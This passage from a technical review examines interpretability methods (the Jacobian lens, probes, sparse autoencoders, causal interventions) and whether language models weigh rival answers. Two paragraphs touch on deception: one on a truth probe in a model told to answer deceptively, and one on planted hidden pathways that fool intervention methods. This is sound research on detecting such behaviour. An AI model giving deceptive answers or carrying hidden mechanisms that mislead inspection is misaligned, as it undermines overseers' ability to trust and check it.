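The model refuses by default unless a known-name feature turns the refusal off. When Lindsey and colleagues artificially activated the known-answer features in the question about Batkin, the model stopped declining and claimed that he plays chess.

By the definitions used here, this is a case of resolution, at least between answering and declining, and not just a fall in activation. Strengthening one group of features weakens another, and the name in the prompt determines which group ends up stronger and therefore whether the model answers.

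The traced circuit still falls short of deliberation. Its known-name features respond to the name, and nothing in it compares the answer "basketball" with the option of declining. When the same model was asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it gave the title of a famous paper that he didn't write. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the familiar name turned off the refusal even though the model had no reliable answer. If the circuit had weighed the quality of that answer against declining, the model should have declined.

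The method has important limits for research on rival candidates. Because the attention weights are fixed, a graph can't show why a head attended to one word instead of another. If a model chooses between two readings by attending to different words, the graph includes the result of that choice but not how it was made. Error terms can also have large effects, and nobody knows what they represent. Lindsey and colleagues say the graphs gave them satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

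The biggest problem is that the graph contains only active features. The "can't answer" features are off when the question is about Jordan, so they don't appear in that graph. The researchers found the inhibition by comparing the two prompts. A candidate that a network has fully suppressed would also be missing, and without a second prompt in which it stays active, researchers might never learn that it had been available.

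### The Jacobian lens

Researchers can use the Jacobian lens, a newer method from Anthropic, to look for concepts that the model could put into words, without tracing the whole computation. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) applies it mainly to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and repeats key results on Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

The Jacobian in the earlier test of neighbouring layers described how one layer responds to a small change in its input. Here it covers all the remaining layers, and it includes effects at later positions in the text. Write x(i, t) for the stream at layer i and position t. The lens matrix for layer i is

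J(i) = average of ∂x(final, t′) / ∂x(i, t),

where the average runs over positions t, over t itself and all later positions t′, and over 1,000 text samples of 128 tokens each. The readout then has the same form as the logit lens, with one matrix added:

Jacobian lens at layer i = N(J(i) x(i)) U.

If J(i) is the identity matrix, the method reduces to the logit lens. J(i) corrects for changes in encoding between layer i and the final layer. Including later positions lets the lens detect a concept that the model may output several words later. For each token, the method gives a direction at each layer that, on average, makes the model more likely to output that token, now or later.

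Because the lens averages effects across texts, its readout may not match the effect in a particular text. Suppose that strengthening some direction by one unit raises the logit of "spider" by 0.8 in one text, by 0 in a second and by 0.4 in a third. The lens assigns the direction an effect of 0.4 in all three, even though it has no effect in the second. A high readout therefore shows that the stream contains something that tends to make the model say "spider", but that something may not have this effect in the text being examined.

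Gurnee and colleagues found that the tuned lens, which is trained to match the model's final prediction, tends to skip intermediate steps. On one prompt whose answer is "red", the Jacobian lens shows "color", then "Mars", then "red", while the tuned lens shows "red" from early in the network. Through most of the network, the Jacobian lens is worse at predicting the next token than either of the other two lenses. Its developers regard this as a strength.

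Their comparison also bears on the apparent early guesses that Gupta and colleagues saw with the tuned lens. In the first third of Sonnet 4.5, removing the tuned lens's constant offset made its readouts almost identical to those of the logit lens. Its better predictions at those layers therefore came from the offset alone, which is the same for every text. Gupta and colleagues studied different models, but this result is what one would expect if frequent words rank highest in the early layers because the lens has no other information to use.

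### Swapping one concept for another

To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to get from webs to spiders and from spiders to eight. The word "spider" is in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it appears in the Jacobian lens at intermediate layers. To test whether the model uses it, Gurnee and colleagues measured how much of the stream lies along the lens directions for "spider" and "ant", then swapped the two amounts. For example, a stream with 3 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant" would then have 0.5 of "spider" and 3 of "ant", with everything outside those two directions unchanged. Sonnet's top answer changed from "8" to "6".

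In 50 prompts of this kind, swapping the concept for a random one from the same category produced the matching answer in 54% of cases in Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Guessing can't explain these rates, because the model's top answer had to be the one implied by the new concept.

Another possibility is that the direction for "ant" already contains some "6", so that the swap inserts the answer and bypasses the second step. In that case, swapping "spider" for "ant" and swapping "8" for "6" should work at the same depth. In Sonnet, the "ant" swap took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic requested from an outside researcher, calls this evidence convincing. But when the reviewer repeated the experiment on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, both swaps worked about equally well on some prompts,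 so the "ant" swap may still insert the answer directly for some questions.

The effect is concentrated in a small part of the stream. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as all sums of a few lens directions, usually no more than 25, with positive weights. They estimated a vector for each intermediate concept without using the lens, then split it into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part explained roughly 10 to 15% of the vector's variance, but swapping it changed the answer to the intended one in 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the remainder did so in 28%, which fell to 6% when they stopped the concept from re-entering the J-space at later layers.

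Some concepts are easier to swap than others. A test of facts about countries, months, animals and numbers checked whether the same swap worked across several questions. Swapping France for China, for example, had to change the capital, language and continent to China's. The swaps produced the right new answer in 42 of 48 trials on countries and in none of the 48 on number words. Most failures occurred when the original concept was only weakly present in the lens. The model might compute with small numbers in some other form.

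A concept can also be present without influencing the task. Given a passage in Spanish, the lens shows "Spanish" at about the same rate whether the model has to name the language, name an author who wrote in it, continue the passage or find a sentence in a different language. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the answers to the first two tasks on nearly every trial but had almost no effect on the other two, and the model went on writing fluent Spanish. The experiment used only eight passages, but the contrast is large, and it shows that even this causally defined readout can rise without affecting the output.

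### Three reasons for a concept to rise and fall

An intermediate step in a calculation can produce the same rise and fall in activation as a rejected answer. Given "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", Opus 4.5 has to compute 21, then 42, then 49. In the Jacobian lens, all three numbers start to become more prominent about a third of the way through the network. Then 21 reaches the top rank about 71% of the way through, 42 about eight percentage points later, and 49 only in the final layers. Each number displaces the one before it, but the model uses 21 to compute 42 rather than considering it as a possible answer. In patching experiments, the numbers affected the output at the same depths where they appear in the lens.

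In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a history of choices between A and B that ended in A, said that the last outcome had made it happy or sad, and asked it to consider whether to repeat or switch. At the end of the prompt, the lens showed words for the plan, such as "repeat" after a happy outcome and "switch" after a sad one. Replacing either plan with the other reversed the model's choice.

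This is good evidence that the model first represents a plan and then uses it to pick a letter. It is weaker evidence of how the model selects the plan. The prompt mentions both options, but only the suitable one was strongly present in the lens, which showed no period when the two were equally strong. A network that goes straight from "sad" to "switch" without comparing the plans would also give these results.

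A third experiment comes closer to real rejection. The model read a sentence that implies a country through clues such as croissants and the Louvre, without naming it. It then had to name either that country or a different one. When the task called for a different one, the model had to avoid answering "France".

Gurnee and colleagues removed the lens direction for the implied concept at two depths, using 63 items that the model normally handled well in both versions. Removing it late in the network made the model less likely to say "France" under either instruction. When they removed it earlier, between 38% and 54% of the way through, the model could still name France, but when told to avoid it, it wrongly said "France" about five times as often.

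So the early trace of "France" helps keep "France" out of the answer. Removing an equally large amount of another concept from the same category had a much smaller effect, so general damage is an unlikely explanation. Here, a represented candidate takes part in the computation that excludes it, which is one requirement for deliberation that the known-name circuit didn't meet. But the instruction rules out France in advance, and the experiment doesn't show how the model picks the country it names instead. To test for comparison, one could strengthen "Italy" in the middle layers and check whether this changes how strongly the network suppresses "France".

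### Tests on other models

Claude's weights are not public, so outside researchers have to test the lens on open models. Neuronpedia's *Jacobian Lens*, a public tool for inspecting such models, shows "spiders" as the top entry when Qwen answers the question about webs, which reproduces the readout but not the swaps. The site has also added lenses for ten more models from the Gemma, Llama, GPT-OSS and Qwen families.

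*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, by a self-described beginner, compared the Jacobian lens with the logit lens on two small GPT-2 models. The Jacobian lens was worse at recovering the model's next token at all 11 layers tested in the smaller model and at 22 of 23 in the larger one. Anthropic's researchers also found their lens worst at this task. More surprisingly, the Jacobian lens was also worse at predicting tokens up to five positions ahead, where averaging over later positions should help it.

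The replication used a lens fitted on 30 texts and then on 150, far fewer than Anthropic's 1,000. The small sample only partly explains the result, because Gurnee and colleagues report that on Sonnet their lens beat both alternatives with as few as ten texts. But the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2, and the replication didn't test intermediate concepts or swaps. It is evidence that the lens may not help with small, old models, but it doesn't undermine the experiments on Claude.

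*A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* accepts the main finding, that models store intermediate results in a form many later components can use, but regards the lens as a rough approximation with omissions and false positives. It adds that the lens identifies what a model represents but shows little about how the model computes it. This limitation is central to claims about deliberation, because a researcher could see "repeat" and "switch" in the stream and swap them successfully without learning whether any component compares them.

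A technical follow-up, *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026), questions the averaging. It reports that most of the Jacobian's size comes from a limited set of position pairs. Some reflect effects on the output at the same position, and others involve a few particular positions in the text. The paper proposes building the lens from only the largest pairs and separating the two groups. The standard lens mixes them, so a word near the top of the readout could be one the model is about to write or a concept it may need much later.

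The lens is also limited by the vocabulary. It has one direction per token, so it can show "spider" but not "the bill is the object of signed". Gurnee and colleagues add that a readout containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how these concepts relate to one another. They have built extensions for longer words and phrases, but two readings of a sentence can relate the same concepts differently, and a list of words would look the same for both.

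### From concepts to the next word

Gurnee and colleagues number layers by depth, from 0 to 100, and divide Sonnet 4.5 into three bands. Up to about layer 38, the lens gives mostly noise. From there to about layer 92, it shows concepts that often persist over several positions and may not appear in the input or the next word. In the last few layers, the lens shows the token the model is about to write.

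In one example, the researchers told Sonnet to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". Partway through "crookedly", the lens showed "orange" at a range of middle layers and the next piece of the word, "edly", at the final layers. On a plot of the two, "orange" would fall as "edly" rose. They were not competing to be the next token, because the model could carry a trace of the fruit and still copy the sentence correctly.

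The middle band may begin a little earlier than the lens suggests. In the first third of the network, the directions for different tokens lie in a small part of the space, so the lens could be missing concepts that are there. The researchers say they can't tell whether the early layers lack such content.

### Competition and "ignition"

The paper's title refers to global workspace theory, an account of conscious access in the brain. In this theory, many specialised processes run in parallel without awareness. Information becomes available for report and reasoning when it enters a shared workspace that broadcasts it to the other processes. The workspace has limited capacity, so information competes to enter it. In the neuronal version of the theory, entry involves "ignition", a late, all-or-none amplification of one interpretation. Gurnee and colleagues look for similar functions in Claude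 and take no position on whether it has experiences.

The J-space has several parallels with broadcast in the brain. About 25 lens directions are active at a typical position in the middle band, and the J-space never accounts for more than 10% of the variance in the stream. MLPs amplify lens directions up to about ten times as much as random ones, and a small set of attention heads copies them between positions. But broadcast in the brain relies on recurrent connections, and a transformer has no loops within a forward pass.

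To look for ignition, they created an ambiguous input. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit", they put a blend of two country names in the next position:

input vector = (1 − α) e(B) + α e(A),

where e(A) and e(B) are the vectors that enter the network for the two names. As α went from 0 to 1, they measured where the stream lay on the line between its values for pure B and pure A. They used 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences.

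In early layers, the stream's position followed the mixture, so a 60/40 blend put it roughly 60% of the way from one country to the other. From about layer 38, the stream stayed near one country as the mixture changed, then jumped to the other at a threshold. At the most ambiguous mixture, the stream was usually near the midpoint in early layers, but by the middle of the band it was close to one country or the other in most trials. The J-space part of the stream showed this split somewhat earlier than the rest. The lens can't have created the jump, because the measurement of the whole stream doesn't use it.

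The output can jump sharply from one interpretation to the other without the two interacting, so the jump alone doesn't show that the model is choosing between them. Suppose one detector turns on when the input contains more than 0.5 of e(A), and another when it contains more than 0.5 of e(B). At α = 0.45 only the B detector is on, and at α = 0.55 only the A detector is. The output switches abruptly even though neither detector affects the other, because the experiment lowers the amount of e(B) whenever it raises the amount of e(A).

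The results at the most ambiguous mixture count against fully independent detectors. If the thresholds varied independently from sentence to sentence, both detectors would be on in about a quarter of trials and both off in another quarter, putting about half of the trials near the midpoint. Gurnee and colleagues report few such cases in the J-space, so the two outcomes seem to be linked. Competition could link them, or the sentence could make one country more likely and the other less likely before the two interact.

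A better test would keep the amount of B constant while increasing A. With two input vectors of length 1 at right angles, a researcher could start with 0.6e(B) + 0.4e(A) and raise the coefficient of A to 0.8. B should turn off if the features compete and stay on if their detectors are independent. However, adding more of A also lengthens the vector, so normalisation reduces B's share from 0.83 to 0.6. The researcher would therefore also need a control run that adds an unrelated vector until B's share falls to the same 0.6. If B turned off only when A was added, that would show competition as defined here.

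The other evidence on competition is that the J-space holds few words at once. In lists of unrelated words, only about six of the words already read were present at any point across all the middle-band layers, and only one or two at a single layer. When a list changed from animals to colours, the animals largely disappeared after a single colour. These changes occur along the sequence, as new topics replace old ones.

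The researchers also asked the model to keep two things in mind while copying a sentence. Two unrelated concepts appeared at the same token about as often as expected by chance. A concept and the answer to a sum shared a token less often, at a rate of 0.09 compared with 0.29 in a control. The answer also reached the top of the lens in fewer trials, 72% instead of 95%. Doing the sum seems to leave less room for other content, but a concept such as fruit and the answer to a sum are not competing interpretations of the same thing.

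Gurnee and colleagues leave open whether any of this resembles the sharp competition for entry in the brain. They discussed such questions during the work with Dehaene and Naccache, two of the theory's developers. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) write that the report changed during these exchanges, partly in response to their queries. Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* credits their model of the brain with inspiring much of the research.

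Gurnee and colleagues also have not identified the mechanism that selects which concepts enter the J-space. The task matters, since the same information can be absent from the J-space when the model only needs it to continue a text and present when the model needs it to answer a question. If Claude compares candidate concepts before one of them enters, the comparison would happen in a part of the computation that the lens does not show.

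## What activation patterns alone cannot establish

A better lens might show more of that computation, but its output would still be a readout, and several problems affect every readout. Other problems affect the interventions that researchers use to check readouts.

### Present but unused

Researchers often look for information in an activation by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property from the activation. For the politician's sentence, they could train one to predict from the stream at "bill" whether the verb takes an object. If the probe scores 95%, either the network represents this property or the probe computes it from other information in the activation, such as the verb's identity.

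Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to help separate these cases. A researcher gives each word an arbitrary label, so that "bill" is always 1 and "song" is always 0, and trains a second probe to predict the labels. The network was never trained on these labels, so the probe can succeed only by memorising words. If it scores 90%, the first probe's 95% is weak evidence that the network represents grammar.

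A probe that passes this check still shows only that the information is present. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, compared the information present in a 12-layer image transformer with the information it uses to count black shapes. The network keeps one stream for each image patch and one for an extra position, called CLS, which it uses for the final answer.

In one experiment, researchers copied activations between a model's runs on two pictures, one with two shapes and the other with one of those shapes removed. They copied the activation for the remaining shape from the two-shape run into the one-shape run at a middle layer. This changed the answer from 1 to 2, even though that shape appears in both pictures. Probes could not accurately recover the count from such activations at the middle layers. In the final layers, probes recovered it with over 90%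 accuracy, but copying the activations no longer changed the answer.

The architecture partly explains the second result. Nothing at a shape's position can reach CLS after the last attention block, so this is an unusually clear case of accurate information that the network can't use. The first result could occur because a patch carries a signal such as "more than one shape", which is enough to change 1 to 2 but not enough for a probe to identify which of ten counts is right.

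Probes can also succeed at every depth. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that a probe separating two kinds of task in Chameleon-7B, an image-and-text model, had ceiling accuracy throughout the network. The paper attributes this to words such as "True" and "or" that identified the task. Interventions had their largest effect at layer 5, but the probe's accuracy could not have shown this.

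In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a probe for truth in the chat version of Gemma-2-9B. The model judged factual statements while instructed to answer deceptively. The researchers ranked SAE features by how closely each aligns with the probe's weights, and again by how sensitive the model's preference for "True" over "False" is to each feature. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

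Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists changed the answer on 13% of statements. Removing 16 that ranked high only for the probe changed it on 6%, and removing 16 random features changed it on 1%. Part of this gap is expected because the researchers chose the shared features for their influence on the answer. When they ranked features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the figures were 12% for the shared features and 8.5% for the probe-only features. The probe-only features therefore have some effect on the answer, but they shift the probe's readout much more than that effect would suggest.

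*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) reports the same gap in recurrent networks that solve Sudoku and mazes. Removing the directions that probes had identified affected these networks about as little as removing random ones.

Researchers sometimes find the correct answer in the activations of a model that has just given a wrong one. On such trials in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on the final layer recovered the correct answer 74% of the time, about 37 times the chance rate. This result does not by itself establish that the model found the answer and then rejected it.

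*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives a counterexample with only two logits. With invented numbers, suppose the first option always has a logit of 5, while the second has 1 when it is wrong and 4 when it is right. The model always chooses the first option, but the second logit reveals which answer is correct. No component has rejected the second option, because the model passes over it simply for having a logit below 5.

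Models also retain much information that is irrelevant to the question. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) gave three models pictures of simple objects and asked questions such as whether there was a blue sphere. Probes on the residual stream recovered nearly everything about the scene, including the material of the sphere and the colours of objects that no question mentioned.

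Much of this information also remained in the tuned-lens trajectories of just two tokens, "Yes" and "No", so the shape of these trajectories depends partly on irrelevant details of the picture. For example, the curve for "Yes" could dip at layer 15 because the sphere is rubber, even if the model's answer was never in doubt.

### One trajectory from two programs

Even a perfect readout of both candidates can fit more than one algorithm. Suppose a three-layer network answers the question about the capital of Illinois, and the log-odds of Springfield over Chicago are −2, −1 and +3 after layers 1, 2 and 3. Two small programs can produce these numbers, both starting with logits of 2 for Springfield and 4 for Chicago after layer 1.

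The first program adds up evidence layer by layer. Layer 2 subtracts 1 from Chicago's logit based on evidence against that answer. Based on further evidence, layer 3 subtracts another 1 from Chicago's logit and adds 3 to Springfield's. The prompt alone determines these amounts, and neither logit affects the other.

In the second program, each candidate inhibits the other. At each layer, a candidate receives support from the prompt and loses half of what its rival had at the previous layer:

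new Springfield = old Springfield + support − 0.5 × old Chicago

new Chicago = old Chicago − 0.5 × old Springfield.

Springfield's support is 2 at layer 2 and 4.5 at layer 3. Its logit becomes 2 + 2 − 2 = 2 at layer 2 and 2 + 4.5 − 1.5 = 5 at layer 3, while Chicago's becomes 4 − 1 = 3 and then 3 − 1 = 2. These are the same logits as in the first program, so we can't tell the two programs apart by following each candidate's logit separately.

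To tell the programs apart, a researcher can add 2 to Springfield after layer 1 and watch Chicago.

| Run | Springfield at layers 1, 2, 3 | Chicago at layers 1, 2, 3 | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either program, unchanged | 2, 2, 5 | 4, 3, 2 | −2, −1, +3 |
| Adding program, Springfield +2 | 4, 4, 7 | 4, 3, 2 | 0, +1, +5 |
| Inhibiting program, Springfield +2 | 4, 4, 7.5 | 4, 2, 0 | 0, +2, +7.5 |

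Chicago's logit stays the same in the adding program and falls in the inhibiting one. In a real network, normalisation could also lower Chicago's logit, so the researcher would need to repeat the test with an unrelated vector of the same size.

A change in the final answer is much less informative. If the researcher adds 4 to Chicago after layer 1 instead, the adding program ends with 6 for Chicago and 5 for Springfield, and the inhibiting program ends with 7 and 1, so both programs answer Chicago. Many of the experiments described earlier edit a candidate and check whether the output changes, which shows that the candidate affects the output but can't show that it competes with another candidate.

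### Gradual averages of sudden changes

Most published trajectories are averages over many prompts. An average might cover four questions whose log-odds each jump from −2 to +2 at a single layer, with the jump at layer 10 for the first question, 12 for the second, 14 for the third and 16 for the fourth.

| Layers | Up to 9 | 10–11 | 12–13 | 14–15 | From 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions past their jump | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
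| Average log-odds | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |

The average log-odds rise steadily over six layers, which could suggest that the model changes its answer gradually. At layer 12, no single question has log-odds near 0, but the average is exactly 0, which could be mistaken for uncertainty. With hundreds of questions, the average would follow a smooth curve instead of rising in steps.

Aligning each question's curve at the layer where it jumps most would recover the sudden change, but it would also make noisy curves show a sharp step at the point of alignment, because random noise has a largest jump somewhere too. Researchers could avoid this by finding the layer with one wording of a question and plotting the curve from another wording. Showing the individual curves alongside the average would be simpler and would often be enough.

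### When a feature switches off

Claims about SAE features have a further weakness, because the features depend on the training run that produced the dictionary. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on ten language models, changing only the random seed between runs. They counted a feature as shared if its direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with that of some feature in the other dictionary. They measured a feature's importance by how much the model's predictions worsened when they set the feature to zero.

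Contrary to what one would expect, the most important features were less reproducible than features chosen at random. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in a second run, compared with about 27 of 50 random features. Results were similar in four other models.

The cause is a handful of extremely large activation values, which early MLPs write and which attract attention to certain tokens. In the middle layers of these five models, these values put over 90% of the variation in the stream along a single direction. An SAE can rebuild that direction in many ways. Let v be a unit vector along it, and let u and w be unit vectors at right angles to v and to each other. One run might learn the features (v + u)/√2 and (v − u)/√2, and another might learn (v + w)/√2 and (v − w)/√2. Each pair adds up to a multiple of v, so both dictionaries are equally accurate.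 But the cosine between a feature from one run and a feature from the other is only 0.5, so no feature in one dictionary matches a feature in the other.

These features look important because removing one disturbs the balance. If the stream contains √2 × v and a researcher removes (v + u)/√2, the stream is left with (v − u)/√2. It has lost half of v and gained a new component along u. Delisle and Tan tested this in four models and found that the part of a feature outside the dominant direction accounted for at least 88% of the damage.

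The problem depends on the model and the type of SAE. It doesn't occur in the two Gemma 2 models, one of which Hanna and Mueller used for their garden-path sentences. Nor does it occur, in any model tested, with SAEs that penalise the total size of the activations, like the kind defined near the start. It affects SAEs that keep a fixed number of the strongest features, here 64. When Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training such an SAE and restored it afterwards, the share of matching features among the top 50 in the affected models rose from 4%–39.5% to 73%–99.5%. But across whole dictionaries, only 44% to 68% of features had a match.

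An SAE that keeps only the 64 strongest features can also create the appearance of competition. Suppose a feature for the object reading has a strength of 0.8 at two neighbouring layers, but ranks 60th at the first and 70th at the second because ten unrelated features have become stronger. Because of the cutoff, the SAE outputs 0.8 and then 0. This looks as if competing features suppressed it, although its strength in the residual stream has not changed.

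SAEs can also score well overall and still miss information. In Qwen-2.5-7B, they accounted for 99.96% of the variation in the stream but missed 33% of the variation outside the dominant direction, where a reading of "the bill" would probably be. The dominant direction's share of the variation also changes with depth. In Pythia-1.4B, it is 93% in the middle of the network and 11% at the end, so a middle dictionary and a late one are not equally reliable when compared.

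"The feature switched off at layer 13" is therefore a statement about one dictionary. To make the same claim about the model, researchers would have to show that features in separately trained dictionaries fall at the same layer, show that the feature's direction is weaker in the residual stream, and rule out re-encoding. Delisle and Tan cite a 2026 study by Gerasimov and colleagues, which found that the subspaces spanned by features largely recurred between runs even though individual features often did not. Tracking a small subspace for each reading may be safer than tracking a single feature.

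### Interventions that create unnatural states

Interventions can answer questions that readouts can't, but they may put the model in a state that no real text would produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that several common methods do this, and they give a geometric reason. Suppose all natural activations lie within a circle of radius 1. Combining the first coordinate of one natural activation, (1, 0), with the second coordinate of another, (0, 1), gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle.

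This is harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers. But suppose a later neuron computes ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 1.5), where h₁ and h₂ are the two coordinates. Inside the circle their sum is never more than about 1.41, so the neuron always outputs 0 there, but at (1, 1) it outputs 0.5. If that output favours the answer the researcher predicted, the experiment will seem to confirm a mechanism that the model never uses.

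In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) added hidden pathways to four real language models. These pathways stay inactive on every test prompt and become active only when an intervention pushes the activations beyond their usual range. Liu and Chen repeated each intervention with the pathways switched off, which showed which results depended on them.

One task used prompts such as "The king from Paris said that", which should lead to "he". The researchers tried distributed alignment search, a popular method that trains a direction so that swapping activations along it produces the expected answer. Three of their four types of hidden pathway drive some neurons outside their normal range. With one of these three in place, training the direction to produce the right answer led it to the hidden pathway, which was the main source of between 81% and 100% of the method's successes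 on this task.

On this task, interventions that worked through a hidden pathway tended to produce activations closer to natural ones than interventions that worked properly, so checking whether the edited activation looked normal did not help detect them. A better check was to hold later neurons within the ranges they take in ordinary runs with the same answer and see how much of the effect remained. This worked well for pathways that push individual neurons out of range, but it was unreliable when each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual.

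Planted pathways show what can go wrong, but not how often. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% in one demanding test, where Liu and Chen prevented the search from using the directions that normally carry the information. This check would have missed unusual combinations of neurons, so the true rates could be higher.

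Adding a Springfield vector might weaken Chicago only through a pathway that is inactive in normal use, which would wrongly suggest that the two normally compete. Self-repair can cause the opposite error by hiding real competition.

### Methods tested on known computations

One way to find out how far to trust a method is to apply it where the right intermediate steps are known. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, trained a small transformer on chains of arithmetic. In the two-step version, the model receives three numbers and computes

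s₂ = x₁ × x₂ + 1, then s₃ = s₂ × x₃ + 1,

keeping only the remainder after division by 50. For 3, 4 and 7, the intermediate result is 13 and the answer is 42, the remainder of 92. Before answering, the model processes six "latent thoughts", which are vectors in place of written reasoning. These are steps along the sequence, not layers, but the lessons about readouts carry over.

The intermediate result was readable at all six steps. The logit lens gave it an average probability between 0.36 and 0.71, depending on the step, and a probe gave it a probability close to 1. Liang and Pan then changed x₂, which made the answer wrong, and restored activations from the original run one position at a time. Restoring the position just before the first step could bring accuracy back to 100%. Restoring the first step recovered about 80% of the answers, the second about 70%, and later steps none.

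A patch that changes nothing doesn't prove that an activation is unused, especially when the network keeps several copies. In another experiment, Liang and Pan let the answer position attend to only one thinking step at a time, and any of the first four was enough to recover most of the accuracy. The third and fourth steps must therefore hold a usable copy. Restoring either one probably had no effect because the earlier steps still held the wrong number. Neither test gave any sign that the last two steps matter, so they are the best example here of a result that is readable but unused.

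In arithmetic chains of four or more steps, even those with 31, only the last one or two intermediate results were readable. The model can manage without a full record because some operations discard information. Multiplying by 10 and keeping the remainder after division by 50, for example, leaves only five possible values, so most of what came before no longer matters. If the divisor is a prime such as 41, multiplying by any of the inputs loses no information. The model then performed much worse, and on long chains even the last intermediate result was no longer readable. In a language task, researchers seldom know which earlier information has become irrelevant, so when they find no trace of something, they can't tell whether the model rejected it or no longer needed it.

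This task has no rival candidates, so it can't show whether a method detects competition. Liu and Chen point to other models with known workings, including compiled transformers, which researchers make by writing a program and converting it directly into weights. One team could compile the adding and inhibiting programs above, and another could try to tell them apart without seeing the code. A method that fails on two three-layer programs shouldn't be trusted to find deliberation in Llama. Passing would be only a first step, since trained networks contain redundancy and self-repair that a compiled program may lack.

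### The dispute over the word "deliberation"

Even if researchers found competition that depends on context and decides the answer, some would still object to calling it deliberation. In *Moving Beyond Content-Specific Computation in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), the philosopher Nicholas Shea argues that a basic deep network learns a large set of links from inputs to outputs. He considers this a good model of tasks that people do automatically, without deliberative reasoning, but thinks that human-like intelligence needs more.

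His argument depends on distinguishing two kinds of computation, both used in human conceptual reasoning. Content-specific computation relies on links between particular contents, such as a learned link from "Illinois" to "Chicago". Non-content-specific computation applies the same operation to any contents, as when a person alphabetizes a list of names.

*On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (2025) goes further and argues that standard definitions of reasoning do not fit what transformers compute. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Beckmann and Queloz are more open to comparisons with human understanding, but they stress that models differ from people in using many dissimilar mechanisms in parallel. An answer could then come from several mechanisms, each contributing to it, without the model comparing candidates in any single place.

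Most of the evidence for deliberation comes from models' behaviour. *A Systematic Comparison of Syllogistic Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (2023) compared models' answers with those of mReasoner, a program that simulates human reasoning and has a setting for how deliberately it reasons. Larger models' answers looked more like those mReasoner gives at its more deliberate settings. The pattern remained when all the correct answers were removed from the comparison, so larger models' greater accuracy doesn't fully explain it.

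In *Deep and shallow thinking in a single forward pass*, the cognitive scientists Hu and Franke looked for a difference between deep and shallow thinking without letting models write out any reasoning. They varied the prompts for questions that have a tempting intuitive answer, and report suggestive evidence that prompts about personality, or even about physical state, shift a model's preference between the intuitive answer and the correct one.

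These results give little support to the stronger claim. A prompt that describes a careful person may make correct answers more likely because careful people give correct answers in the training text. The adding and inhibiting programs also show that similar answers can come from different processes.

Shea's distinction is more useful because it suggests an experiment. If Springfield inhibits Chicago only through a link learned for those two cities, the network has learned one particular correction. Researchers could test this with prompts that name two invented towns and give evidence about which is the capital. If strengthening one town's activation still weakened the other's, and the evidence determined which town prevailed, the network would have a general way of comparing candidates. That would be a much better reason to use the word "deliberation", although it would not satisfy people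 who reserve the word for conscious thought.

### Tests for a claim of resolution

A claim that a model resolved an ambiguity between its layers should pass these tests:

1. Each candidate has its own trace, which appears in separately trained dictionaries or probes and is weaker in matched sentences that rule the candidate out.
2. Changing either trace changes the probability of that candidate's continuation on individual prompts, and not only on average.
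3. Strengthening one candidate weakens the other by more than an unrelated vector of the same size does.
4. Changing the evidence in the context, for example from "rejected" to "arrived", changes which candidate wins.
5. Blocking the effect of one candidate on the other changes the model's answer in cases where the competition is supposed to decide it.
6. The results hold with small edits that keep later neurons within their normal ranges, and the researchers have measured self-repair.
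7. The same method can tell adding from inhibiting in a model whose algorithm is known.

To show deliberation as defined at the start, researchers would also have to find the component that compares the two candidates and confirm its role by editing its inputs.
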